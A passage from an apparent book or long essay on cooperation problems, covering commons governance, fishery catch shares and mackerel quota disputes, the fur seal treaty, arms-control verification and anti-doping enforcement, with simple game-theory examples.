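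The quality of an irrigation system's institutions was among the strongest predictors of how it would fare decades later. The best models were right 84 per cent of the time when predicting whether farms at the end of the canal would have enough water, compared with 69 per cent for always predicting yes. But the test set had only about 22 systems, so one prediction changes the accuracy by almost five percentage points. Frey and Pokharel make no causal claim, because earlier successes may have shaped the institutions that the first survey recorded.

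Pedrazzini and colleagues reviewed 135 papers on why individuals cooperate and found that incentives, communication, social norms and anonymity all affect cooperation. These findings fit the principles, but 102 of the papers were experiments, and researchers have rarely run such experiments in working commons.

### Small communities and excluded outsiders

Favourable conditions may explain some of the success credited to the principles. In Ostrom's oldest cases, people expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, so they had a high discount factor. They also knew one another's reputations and weren't divided by great differences in wealth or ethnicity. A small community isn't enough by itself, since Mawelle failed with only about 300 fishermen. But the principles might work much less well among strangers who expect to leave.

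Members of a commons, like those of the price cartel described earlier, can cooperate successfully at other people's expense. Törbel's villagers kept newcomers off the alp, and for a long time late marriage, celibacy and emigration held down the number of villagers who needed it. Some of the burden of preserving the pasture therefore fell on people who never got to use it.

### From villages to the globe

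The largest group in Ostrom's book had about 15,000 users, and every case lay within a single country. Her eighth principle was that larger commons should be governed in nested layers. In an irrigation system, for example, the farmers on each ditch maintain it, a canal organisation handles disputes between ditches, and a wider body manages the river.

The Los Angeles users likewise worked basin by basin. In the nearby Mojave region, one agency instead went to court in 1966 to settle water rights across an area with fifteen basins. The users did not agree on whether they shared a single water source or whether all of it was overused. The case stopped in 1974 with no limit on pumping. Ostrom blames the failure on the attempt to solve every problem at regional scale through one body.

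Elinor Ostrom was cautious about applying local lessons to the whole world. In a 1999 article in *Science*, she and four co-authors noted that global commons involve more people, greater cultural differences and faster change, and that states usually have to consent to a rule before it binds them. They added that people have only one globe to experiment with. Ten years later she argued that cities, regions and countries should start cutting greenhouse gas emissions without waiting for a world treaty, partly because many of the measures also bring local benefits. She acknowledged that others could free-ride on their efforts.

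Nesting small groups within larger ones helps most when each small group can solve part of the problem and keep much of the benefit, as the Los Angeles users did. When restraint is worthwhile only if nearly everyone joins, a small group has little reason to start. The members of the top layer then face the original trap themselves, and if they are states, there is no higher government to recognise their rules or provide a court.

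## Fisheries: limiting who may fish and dividing the catch

At Mawelle, each new net took fish that the existing nets would have caught. A government that controls its coastal waters can limit the year's total catch and close the fishery once boats have landed that amount. If it sets the limit low enough and enforces it, the stock survives. But the limit doesn't divide the fish among the boats, so their owners race to catch as much as they can before the fishery closes.

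### Why a cap produces a race

Suppose ten boats share a limit of 1,000 tonnes, and each catches 5 tonnes a day. The season lasts 20 days, and each boat lands 100 tonnes, worth 100,000. For 40,000, an owner can fit equipment that doubles his daily catch. If only one owner buys it, the season shortens to 18 days, and he lands 182 tonnes while the others land 91. If the other nine already have it, an owner who holds out lands only 53. Buying pays in both cases. Once all ten have bought it, the season lasts ten days and each boat lands 100 tonnes again, but every owner is 40,000 poorer.

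A joint US-Canadian commission limited the annual halibut catch off Alaska, but for decades almost anyone with a boat could fish. As more people did, managers shortened the season to stay within the limit. By the early 1990s, the main fishing areas opened only two or three times a year, for about 24 hours each time. Crews went out in bad weather because staying in port could cost them much of a year's halibut income. The catch reached the docks all at once, so processors froze most of it, although fresh fish sold for more.

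In 1995 the US government gave each qualifying owner an individual quota, a fixed percentage of the year's limit, and opened the season for about eight months. In the example above, a boat with a quota of 100 tonnes lands 100 tonnes with or without the new equipment, so its owner has no reason to buy it. He can also wait for calm weather or a better price. Economists call such quotas catch shares. Owners with high fishing costs can usually sell them to owners with lower costs.

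A share is also worth more when the stock grows and officials can raise the limit, so its owner has a reason to accept a low limit now. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) argues that fleets racing for fish instead lobby for ever larger limits. But a share owner can still gain at the others' expense by landing fish he doesn't report. He may also throw small fish back dead to save his quota for more valuable ones. Officials therefore have to check each boat's catch as well as the total.

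### Evidence and objections

Costello and his colleagues compiled records of 11,135 commercial fisheries from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 per cent of its highest catch up to then. About 27 per cent of the world's fisheries were collapsed by this measure in 2003. Among the 121 with catch shares, the rate was about half that of the others.

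Before catch shares began to spread in the late 1970s, the fisheries that later adopted them were heading towards collapse much like the rest. This suggests that officials did not introduce catch shares mainly where fish were already plentiful. Costello and colleagues also compared these fisheries with others in the same ecosystem, or for the same genus or species. The collapse rate was about 7 percentage points lower with catch shares, and the gap widened by roughly half a point a year, about enough to cancel the worsening trend elsewhere.

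These comparisons can't fully adjust for the quality of government. Many of the catch-share fisheries were in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, which have capable fisheries agencies. Catch shares also come with a scientific limit on the total catch, which many of the other fisheries lacked, so some of the benefit may come from the limit itself. In a 2010 study of North American programmes, the ecologist Timothy Essington found that catch shares made catches steadier from year to year but didn't consistently increase the amount of fish in the sea.

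There is better evidence that catch shares slow the race. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (2017), Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith compared each of 39 American fisheries, before and after it adopted catch shares, with a matched fishery that had none. On average, catch shares lengthened the fishing season. This method accounts for lasting differences between the paired fisheries, but not for other events that affected only one of them when the rules changed.

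Other objections concern who gains. Alaskan halibut quota went free to people who had owned or leased boats that landed halibut in the late 1980s. Deckhands got none, and most later entrants had to buy quota. The number of boats fell from more than 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 within a few years, which cut costs but also eliminated crew jobs. Some small coastal villages lost much of their access to the fishery as residents sold their quota. The programme's rules are meant to limit the concentration of quota by capping individual holdings and requiring many later buyers to be on board when their quota is fished.

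The government could have auctioned the quotas and kept the money for the public, but free quotas gave boat owners, who might have blocked the reform, a reason to accept it. The quotas were a side payment, a benefit given to those who would otherwise lose from an agreement in return for their consent. Side payments matter even more between states, because nobody can force a state to join an agreement.

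### Paying seal hunters to stop

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific. In the late nineteenth century the most important were the Pribilofs, owned by the United States, and the Commander Islands, owned by Russia. Hunters on land could pick out young males, which the herd could spare because one bull mates with many females. Canadian and later Japanese crews shot seals at sea. Many seals sank before the crews could reach them, and many others were nursing mothers whose pups then starved. Taking a skin at sea therefore did far more damage to the herd than taking one on land.

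A first attempt to limit sealing failed because it left out a competitor. In 1893 an international tribunal restricted sealing by Americans and by British subjects, including Canadians, but its rules didn't bind Japan, and Japanese boats later joined the hunt. By 1911 the Pribilof herd had shrunk from perhaps two million seals to about 200,000.

In 1911 the United States, Japan, Russia and Britain, acting for Canada, signed the North Pacific Fur Seal Convention. They banned sealing at sea, except for traditional hunting by indigenous people. In return, the United States and Russia each promised Canada and Japan 15 per cent apiece of the skins from their islands. Japan, which also had a small breeding island, promised 10 per cent of its skins to each of the other three. Because the herd would take years to recover, the United States advanced Canada and Japan 200,000 dollars each. All four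 closed their ports to boats that hunted seals at sea and refused skins without proof of legal origin.

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that the treaty made each party better off than under open hunting, gave none of them a reason to leave, and kept outsiders from taking over the hunt.

Suppose, for example, that a protected herd yields skins worth 20 a year on land. If two other countries hunt at sea, each earns 3 and the island country earns 6. A ban on hunting at sea raises the total from 12 to 20, so the island country can pay each of the others 4 and still keep 12. But one of those two countries might earn 7 by giving up its payment and hunting at sea again while the other obeys the ban.

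If cheating ends the agreement, the cheat earns 7 once and then 3 a year, instead of 4 every year. In the repeated game, cheating is still profitable if the cheat's discount factor is below 0.75. Closing the main markets to illegal skins makes compliance depend less on how much the cheat values future earnings. If illegal skins then sell for half price, the cheat earns only 3.5 in the first year, less than the 4 it would earn by complying.

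Outsiders are harder to buy off, because the recovering herd attracts them and more may always come. In the example, paying two more hunting countries 4 each would leave the island country with 4, less than the 6 it earned before the treaty. The convention relied on trade controls instead. London dressed and sold most of the world's sealskins, and other important buyers were in member countries too. A captain who switched to an outsider's flag could still kill seals, but he had few good places to sell the skins.

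By 1940 the Pribilof herd had grown to well over a million seals. The treaty ended in 1941, after Japan gave notice and complained that seals were eating valuable fish, but the same four countries agreed on a similar one in 1957. These countries had unusual advantages. Together they controlled the breeding islands and most of the hunting fleet, officials could inspect the legal harvest on land, and stopping the hunt at sea created a large enough gain to compensate those who gave it up.

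### Mackerel: agreement on the total, not on the shares

Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic swim through the waters of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland, and international waters where Russia also fishes. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments each year on how much their fleets can safely catch. In October 2024 the six coastal parties agreed on a total of 576,958 tonnes for 2025, the amount ICES had advised, according to the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*. But they hadn't agreed on how to divide it, and the fishing nations' quotas for that year added up to 760,714 tonnes.

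Mackerel catches have exceeded ICES's advice by an average of 39 per cent since 2010, according to its *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025).

| Thousand tonnes | Advised limit | Sum of national quotas | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (estimate) |

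A government gives up little by accepting the total catch limit while it remains free to choose its own share. In Alaska, the race for halibut mostly wasted money, because managers could close the season when boats reached the limit. Nobody has that power over the whole mackerel fishery, so the race there also depletes the fish.

The fish have also moved. Iceland's boats landed 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005 and 112,286 tonnes in 2008, which gave Iceland a claim that older sharing arrangements did not provide for. If recent catches strengthen a country's claim, every government has a reason to set a high quota before the bargaining ends.

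In September 2025 ICES estimated the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below its critical limit of 3.07 million. It advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026, 70 per cent below its advice for 2025. That December the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands reached a partial deal that runs through 2028. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) lists shares for the four that total 79.45 per cent of 299,010 tonnes.

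It includes side payments. After bilateral transfers and other adjustments, the UK's share rises from 25.36 to 30.55 per cent, and the other three give up the same amount between them. The Scottish Government says the UK's accompanying agreement with Norway concerns access for mackerel fishing, so the UK seems to have received part of the quota in return for access.

The higher total had some scientific basis. The Faroese government defended it as following an ICES principle for long-term management, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*. ICES had calculated the figure as one of its alternatives, in which fishing pressure falls in proportion to the stock. It had based its stricter advice on its guidelines for stocks below the critical limit. PelAC (2026), an EU advisory council on fisheries, noted that two ICES groups had made conflicting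 recommendations after those guidelines changed. ICES estimated a 50 per cent chance that the stock would still be below the limit in 2027 at the advised catch, 57 per cent at the four parties' figure, and 79 per cent if catches stayed at their 2025 level.

Dividing the catch was a bigger obstacle than setting its total. Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing* reported the EU fishing industry's complaint that the deal rewarded countries for inflating their quotas. The four parties to the deal had taken 71 per cent of the 2024 catch. The deal leaves 20.55 per cent for everyone else, close to the 19 per cent that the EU and Greenland caught that year. The shares could therefore add up to 100 per cent only if the EU dropped its claim to a larger historical share and Russia, which had caught 9 per cent, almost stopped fishing. Further talks in March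 2026 failed, according to The Brussels Times' *North Atlantic mackerel talks stall as overfishing fears clash with diplomacy*.

Russia instead raised its 2026 quota to 67,548 tonnes. The other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in international waters, responded by limiting Russian catches there to 1,495 tonnes. From 28 August they were to stop refuelling Russian boats that exceeded the limit and stop taking fish from them at sea. The EU, the UK and Iceland also planned to close their ports to mackerel caught above the limit. These measures resemble the seal treaty's, but Russia can land and sell mackerel at home. The European Commission called the measures insufficient in a statement carried by Perishable News, *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026).

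In September 2026 ICES raised its advised mackerel catch for 2027 to 352,938 tonnes, 102 per cent more than for 2026. It put the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes and forecast 3.34 million for 2028, according to Strong's *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (2026). The stock grew much less than the advised catch. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, explains that the stock estimate is only just above the critical limit, but that crossing this limit changes the advice sharply. The advised catch for 2027 is only 18 per cent above the total that the four parties had set for 2026.

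The figures give little support to a Scottish industry leader's claim, made to Strong, that the recovery vindicated that decision. In the 2025 forecast, fishing at the four parties' total instead of the advised catch changed the 2026 spawning stock by less than 1 per cent. Even a complete halt to fishing would have left it at only 2.78 million tonnes. The rise to 3.2 million is therefore probably due to more young fish or revised estimates rather than restraint in 2026.

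At talks in London on 20–22 October, the six coastal parties accepted the new advice as their total for 2027 but again failed to agree on shares, according to Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*. The record of the talks also showed that the Faroe Islands had transferred about 8,080 tonnes of mackerel quota to Russia. In November the fisheries commission adopted the same total, with 1,765 tonnes set aside for Russia and sanctions if it catches more. Russia voted against the measure, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*.

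## Making cheating visible: arms control and anti-doping

The mackerel states publish their quotas and catches, so each can see roughly what the others are doing, and their quarrel is over shares. Other rivals have agreed on a limit and how to divide it, but still have to find out whether everyone is keeping to it. Suppose a cheat keeps his gain whether or not anyone catches him. Complying is then the better choice when

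$$p \times L > G,$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection, $L$ is what detection costs him and $G$ is his gain from cheating.

Suppose a country would gain 10 by hiding banned missiles and lose 40 if its rival found them. The chance of detection must then exceed 25 per cent to deter it. If the country has 100 military sites and inspectors visit 20 at random each year, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding missiles hidden at a single site, which is too low. Six more visits would be enough, and so would raising the loss above 50. If the country needs two sites to hide the missiles, the chance rises to 36 per cent and 20 visits are enough.

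A court can raise $L$ by increasing a fine, but between states $L$ is only the penalty the injured side is willing and able to impose after it catches a cheat.

### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Crews could drive many of these missiles at night, which made them hard to track by satellite. The treaty therefore combined several kinds of checks, according to its text in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*.

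Each government first told the other how many missiles and launchers it had and where they were, and updated the figures every six months. It gave 30 days' notice before destroying any, and reported a missile's movement within 48 hours of its arrival. These declarations gave inspectors specific claims to check, and a missile in the wrong place was a violation whatever the reason.

Inspectors visited the declared bases at the start and watched the destruction of the missiles. They could also visit current and former missile sites at short notice, 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end. American inspectors permanently monitored the gates of a factory in Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union assembled a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. Soviet inspectors did the same at a former missile plant in Utah.

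Inspectors had no right to search places that were never listed. To monitor those places, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them. In the first three years, either side could ask the other to open the shelter roofs at a base for longer-range mobile missiles and leave the missiles in view for several hours. To cheat, a government would have needed a secret base as well as secret missiles. By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

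New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 nuclear warheads deployed on 700 long-range missiles and bombers. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile. Inspectors could therefore pick a missile at random and count its warheads, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. The host country could cover the warheads to hide their design.

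Random checks make widespread cheating risky. Suppose one missile in ten carries extra warheads. Ten checks a year have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one such missile in the first year, and an 88 per cent chance over two years. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections of all kinds a year, and both made all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. They also notified each other of changes, such as a bomber leaving its home country for more than 24 hours. By early 2018 they had exchanged more than 14,700 notifications and made 252 inspections, and both were within the warhead limit, with 1,444 for Russia and 1,350 for the United States.

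### Chemical inspectors and no biological ones

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. Members declare their weapons and the factories that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors visit both. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles, which had totalled about 72,000 tonnes.

The system works much less well against weapons that a member doesn't declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later blamed its air force for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another member country. No member did so for more than 25 years, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser and invited a demand in return.

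The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

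Inspectors may not explain all of the difference between the two conventions, because biological weapons are also harder to inspect for than chemical ones. Making militarily useful quantities of a nerve agent takes tonnes of chemicals and specialised plant. A laboratory can destroy a bacterial culture within hours and regrow it from a tiny sample, and the equipment that grows it also makes vaccines. Members of the biological convention spent years drafting an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and biological defence laboratories.

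### When inspection helps an enemy

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) develops the second of these objections into a general theory. It argues that states that fear cheating don't simply agree to inspect each other because inspections good enough to catch a cheat may also show an enemy what to attack.

Their version of the deterrence condition allows for secret programmes that may take several attempts to succeed. In simplified notation, an agreement deters cheating when

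$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k.$$

In each period, a cheat spends $k$ on arming. With probability $\lambda$ he succeeds and gains $G$, and his new weapons become obvious. If he fails, the other side detects the attempt with probability $\tau$. If he is discovered in either way, he loses his reward for complying, which is at most $S$, the amount that both sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. As before, $\delta$ is the discount factor.

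The condition is easier to meet when detection is better or the weapon takes longer to build. Suppose spies have a 20 per cent chance each year of noticing a secret programme. A one-year programme has an 80 per cent chance of escaping notice, but a five-year programme has only a 33 per cent chance. The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 could limit battleships without inspections because spies and newspapers could follow their construction for years.

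When spies and satellites are not enough, a country has to admit inspectors, and it will do so only if the other side would rather keep the agreement than exploit what the inspectors see. Suppose inspections need at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation, but any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance would also reveal how to destroy the country's other missiles. No agreement is then possible, even though both sides want one. If a less revealing method raises the 50 per cent ceiling to 70, any inspection with a 60 to 70 per cent chance of detection will work.

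In the INF talks in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to sensitive factories. A later proposal confined permanent monitoring to one plant, where a sensor could detect a banned missile without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

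Iraq shows how serious the problem can be. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to investigate that office because it had also hidden the weapons programmes. But Saddam had legitimate security concerns about letting them in, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

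Coe and Vaynman chose three settings to test their theory: Iraq, the Cold War and the years between the world wars. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, so the theory covers a large share of that spending even if it fails elsewhere. However, much of the evidence consists of officials' statements about the risks of inspection, and a government that simply wants to keep arming could cite the same risks. Some leaders also think they can win an arms race. Coe and Vaynman reply that even these leaders should prefer to gain superiority more cheaply, by agreement. But a rival that still hopes to catch up has little reason to accept such an agreement.

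### How the missile treaties ended

The INF Treaty's ban was permanent, but the right to inspect lasted only 13 years, until 2001. In 2014, when the United States began accusing Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, neither side could send inspectors to check.

According to the U.S. State Department (2018), Russia acknowledged the missile, the 9M729, only after American officials published its Russian name. Russia then said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres. The two sides' experts met five times without settling the matter. Russia made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. A government that wants to prove such a charge may have to reveal how it knows, which can make the next violation harder to detect.

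In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article called "After Detection—What?" The United States had no good answer in this case. It could threaten to leave the treaty, but leaving would also free Russia to deploy the missiles openly. Some American officials wanted to leave anyway, because China had never joined and was building many such missiles. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and withdrew that August, and Russia ended its participation the same day, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*.

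Inspections under New START ended before the treaty's limits did. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, although the two presidents extended the treaty for five years in 2021. In August 2022 Russia blocked American inspections, and in November it postponed a meeting of the commission that handled disputes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. He argued that Russia couldn't open its nuclear sites to Americans given how Washington and its NATO allies were acting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

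Putin also accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. If he meant it, the war had worsened the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. But suspending the treaty was also a way to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine, and it's hard to separate that motive from security concerns.

The United States responded by barring Russian inspectors but continued to announce its missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported that it could not certify Russia's compliance and that Russia was still withholding notifications and data.

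In September 2025 Russia offered to respect New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Satellites could still have counted silos and submarines, but either side could have added warheads to its existing missiles undetected. Donald Trump said the idea sounded good, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply. For the first time in more than half a century, no agreement limited the two largest nuclear arsenals.

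That same day Trump called for a new and better treaty, and the two countries agreed to restore high-level contacts between their armed forces. American officials discussed a wider treaty with Russia in Geneva on 23 February and were due to meet Chinese officials the next day, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters: US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026). China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, China wants both countries to make large cuts before it accepts any limit. A limit that suits an American president against Russia alone may now look too low against Russia and China together.

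The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

### Doping as a race for rank

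Two evenly matched runners deciding whether to take a drug are in the same position as the two factories that competed for a contract by paying for overtime. If both take it, their chances are still even, but each has spent money and risked his health. With the same payoffs, doping improves a runner's expected result by 2, whatever the other runner does.

If a ban would lower a runner's payoff by 20, a chance of detection above 10 per cent is enough to keep him clean. Everyone gains from enforcing the ban except runners who respond unusually well to the drug or are better than their rivals at avoiding detection. Clean runners gain the most, because without enforcement they have to choose between losing and risking their health.

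The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999, writes the anti-doping rules for Olympic sport and oversees the agencies and laboratories that apply them. An official watches the athlete produce a urine sample, which the athlete divides between two sealed bottles. The laboratory tests one without knowing whose it is and keeps the other in case the athlete disputes the result. An athlete who dopes deliberately usually faces a four-year ban.

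Testing only at competitions would miss most doping, because athletes can take drugs while training and stop early enough to test clean. Leading athletes therefore have to report where they will be sleeping and training, and name one hour a day when a tester can find them at a particular place. Three missed tests or incorrect reports within 12 months can bring a ban of up to two years. The rule is intrusive, but athletes can't compete at the top level without accepting it, so they have less power to refuse than states do.

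Some forms of doping are still hard to detect. Small doses of EPO, a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, can disappear from urine within a day or so. Athletes can also store their own blood and reinject it before a race, which leaves no foreign substance to find. In 2009 WADA introduced the biological passport, a record of each athlete's blood values over time that testers can check for the effects of doping.

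One measure, the OFF-score, is the amount of haemoglobin in grams per litre minus 60 times the square root of the percentage of young red cells. A runner with 150 grams per litre and 1 per cent young cells scores 90. After a transfusion he has more haemoglobin, and his body responds by making fewer red cells. If his haemoglobin rises to 165 grams per litre and his young cells fall to 0.4 per cent, his score rises to 127.

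The passport software compares each result with the range it predicts from the athlete's earlier ones, and flags values that a clean athlete would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. Among 5,000 clean athletes, that could still mean 50 false alarms, so experts review the record before anyone brings a case. Careful dopers can also stay within their range. In a 2011 study, Michael Ashenden and colleagues gave ten volunteers small doses of EPO for up to 12 weeks, and the software flagged none of them.

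Laboratories keep samples for up to ten years so that they can retest them as methods improve. The International Olympic Committee retested samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games and caught more than 100 athletes. Late detection is a weaker deterrent, though, because an athlete may have retired and spent the winnings by then.

### How many athletes dope

For years, 1 to 2 per cent of athletes' samples worldwide tested positive for doping, and recently fewer than 1 per cent have. Such low rates could mean that doping is rare or that tests seldom detect it. In 2018 Rolf Ulrich and colleagues published a survey of athletes at the 2011 world athletics championships in Daegu, South Korea, using a method that let people admit doping without giving themselves away.

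Each athlete thought of someone's birthday. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise the athlete said whether he or she had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Only the athlete knew which question a "yes" answered. About a third of the athletes would get the harmless question, and half of those would say yes. If $d$ is the share who doped, the expected share of yes answers is

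$$\tfrac{2}{3}d + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

About 46 per cent said yes, which gives an estimate for $d$ of about 44 per cent. At the Pan-Arab Games later that year, the estimate was 57 per cent.

The method depends on athletes following the instructions. If one in five athletes at Daegu had pressed "yes" without reading the question, the same answers would imply that only 23 per cent of the rest had doped. In 2022, Andrea Petróczi and colleagues revisited the survey using a second set of questions that many of the same athletes had also answered. Athletes were shown several statements, one of them about doping, and reported only how many applied to them. This method put doping at 21 per cent at Daegu, with a margin of error from about 10 to 33 per cent, and at 11 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games. The researchers also found signs that many athletes at Daegu had not followed the instructions.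 Ulrich and colleagues replied in 2023 that the second method probably underestimated doping, because athletes could hide it by reporting a smaller number.

Blood samples provide a partial check on the surveys. Raphaël Faiss and colleagues estimated in 2020 that about 18 per cent of the endurance athletes at Daegu had manipulated their blood. That estimate is consistent with either survey, because many drugs leave no trace in the blood values they examined. Nobody knows the true figure, but all of these estimates are far above 2 per cent.

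The gap between the share of athletes who dope and the share of tests that are positive gives a rough idea of how well tests work. If 44 per cent of athletes dope and 1 per cent of tests are positive, a test catches a doper about 2.3 per cent of the time. A doper tested four times a year then has about a 9 per cent chance of being caught that year. That is not quite enough to deter someone who would lose ten times as much from a ban as he gains from doping. If 21 per cent of athletes dope instead, the chance is about 18 per cent, which would deter him.

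### Inspectors with something to lose

National anti-doping agencies mostly test their own country's athletes, and sports federations earn money from stars whose positive tests would embarrass them. In 2020 a French court convicted Lamine Diack, a former president of world athletics, of corruption for taking money to delay action against Russian dopers. An inspector may also fail to search thoroughly, which is much harder to prove than a bribe.

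In Russia the inspectors took part in the cheating. Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran the Moscow laboratory, described how his staff at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi passed dirty urine samples through a hole in the wall at night. Security officers opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and the staff refilled them with clean urine that athletes had provided months earlier. The Canadian lawyer Richard McLaren, who investigated for WADA, concluded in 2016 that more than 1,000 athletes had been involved in or benefited from the wider scheme.

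Witnesses, rather than routine testing, exposed the scheme. Vitaly Stepanov, an employee of Russia's anti-doping agency, had been writing to WADA about Russian doping since 2010, and in 2014 he and his wife Yuliya, a runner, took their evidence to a German television channel. Witnesses were also decisive against Lance Armstrong, who won seven Tours de France without a doping ban. The US Anti-Doping Agency built its 2012 case largely on his former teammates' testimony.

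In 2019 WADA banned Russia's flag and anthem from major events for four years after finding that someone had altered data from the Moscow laboratory. The Court of Arbitration for Sport halved the ban, and many Russian athletes competed under a neutral name. A harsher ban would have punished more clean athletes for what officials had done.

WADA has its own conflict of interest, because governments provide half of its budget and the Olympic movement the other half. Twenty-three Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug in 2021. China's anti-doping agency blamed contamination in a hotel kitchen, and WADA did not appeal. When journalists revealed the case in 2024, the head of the US agency accused WADA of a cover-up. A Swiss prosecutor appointed by WADA found no sign of favouritism and considered the decision not to appeal reasonable. WADA in turn accused the US agency of letting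 athletes who had doped keep competing while they served as informants.

The US government withheld its 2024 contribution to the World Anti-Doping Agency, about 3.6 million dollars and the largest owed by any single country. Funders can withhold money to make a lax inspector work harder, but also to protect their own athletes. An inspector that depends on money from those it inspects will have trouble convincing anyone that it is impartial.

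The Enhanced Games, whose first edition was scheduled for May 2026 in Las Vegas, allow athletes to use many drugs that WADA bans, under medical supervision. The organisers argue that open use is safer than secret use. Open use removes the deception, but athletes who want to win still have to consider what their rivals are taking. World Aquatics, which governs swimming, responded in 2025 with a rule that lets it exclude anyone who takes part in such events. Like the ports that refused illegal sealskins, it is trying to deter people from leaving the agreement.

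### Why missiles were easier to police

Cheating is easier to detect in missile control than in sport. Missiles are large, they come from a few factories, and a force big enough to change the military balance takes years to build. An athlete can take a drug in a minute, and the evidence may be gone by the next day. Anti-doping agencies also have to monitor thousands of athletes around the world. A positive test is harder to interpret than a missile on a launcher, because it may come from a contaminated supplement.

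The inspectors' motives also differed. American inspectors in Votkinsk worked for the government that a hidden missile would have threatened, so they had a strong motive to look for one. A national anti-doping agency hurts its own country's team when it catches a champion. Testing might work better if rival countries tested each other's athletes, but they would then have a motive to invent violations, so someone impartial would still have to judge the cases.

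Punishment is easier in sport than in arms control. A federation can ban a runner for four years, and the other runners lose nothing. But the United States could punish Russia for the 9M729 missile only by giving up a treaty that also restrained Russia. Missile inspectors were likely to detect cheating, but the penalty was weak, and both treaties ended when a party decided it could do without them. In sport, the penalty is severe but cheats are unlikely to be caught, and the rules have survived despite a great deal of doping.

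## Floors under wages and safety: international labour standards

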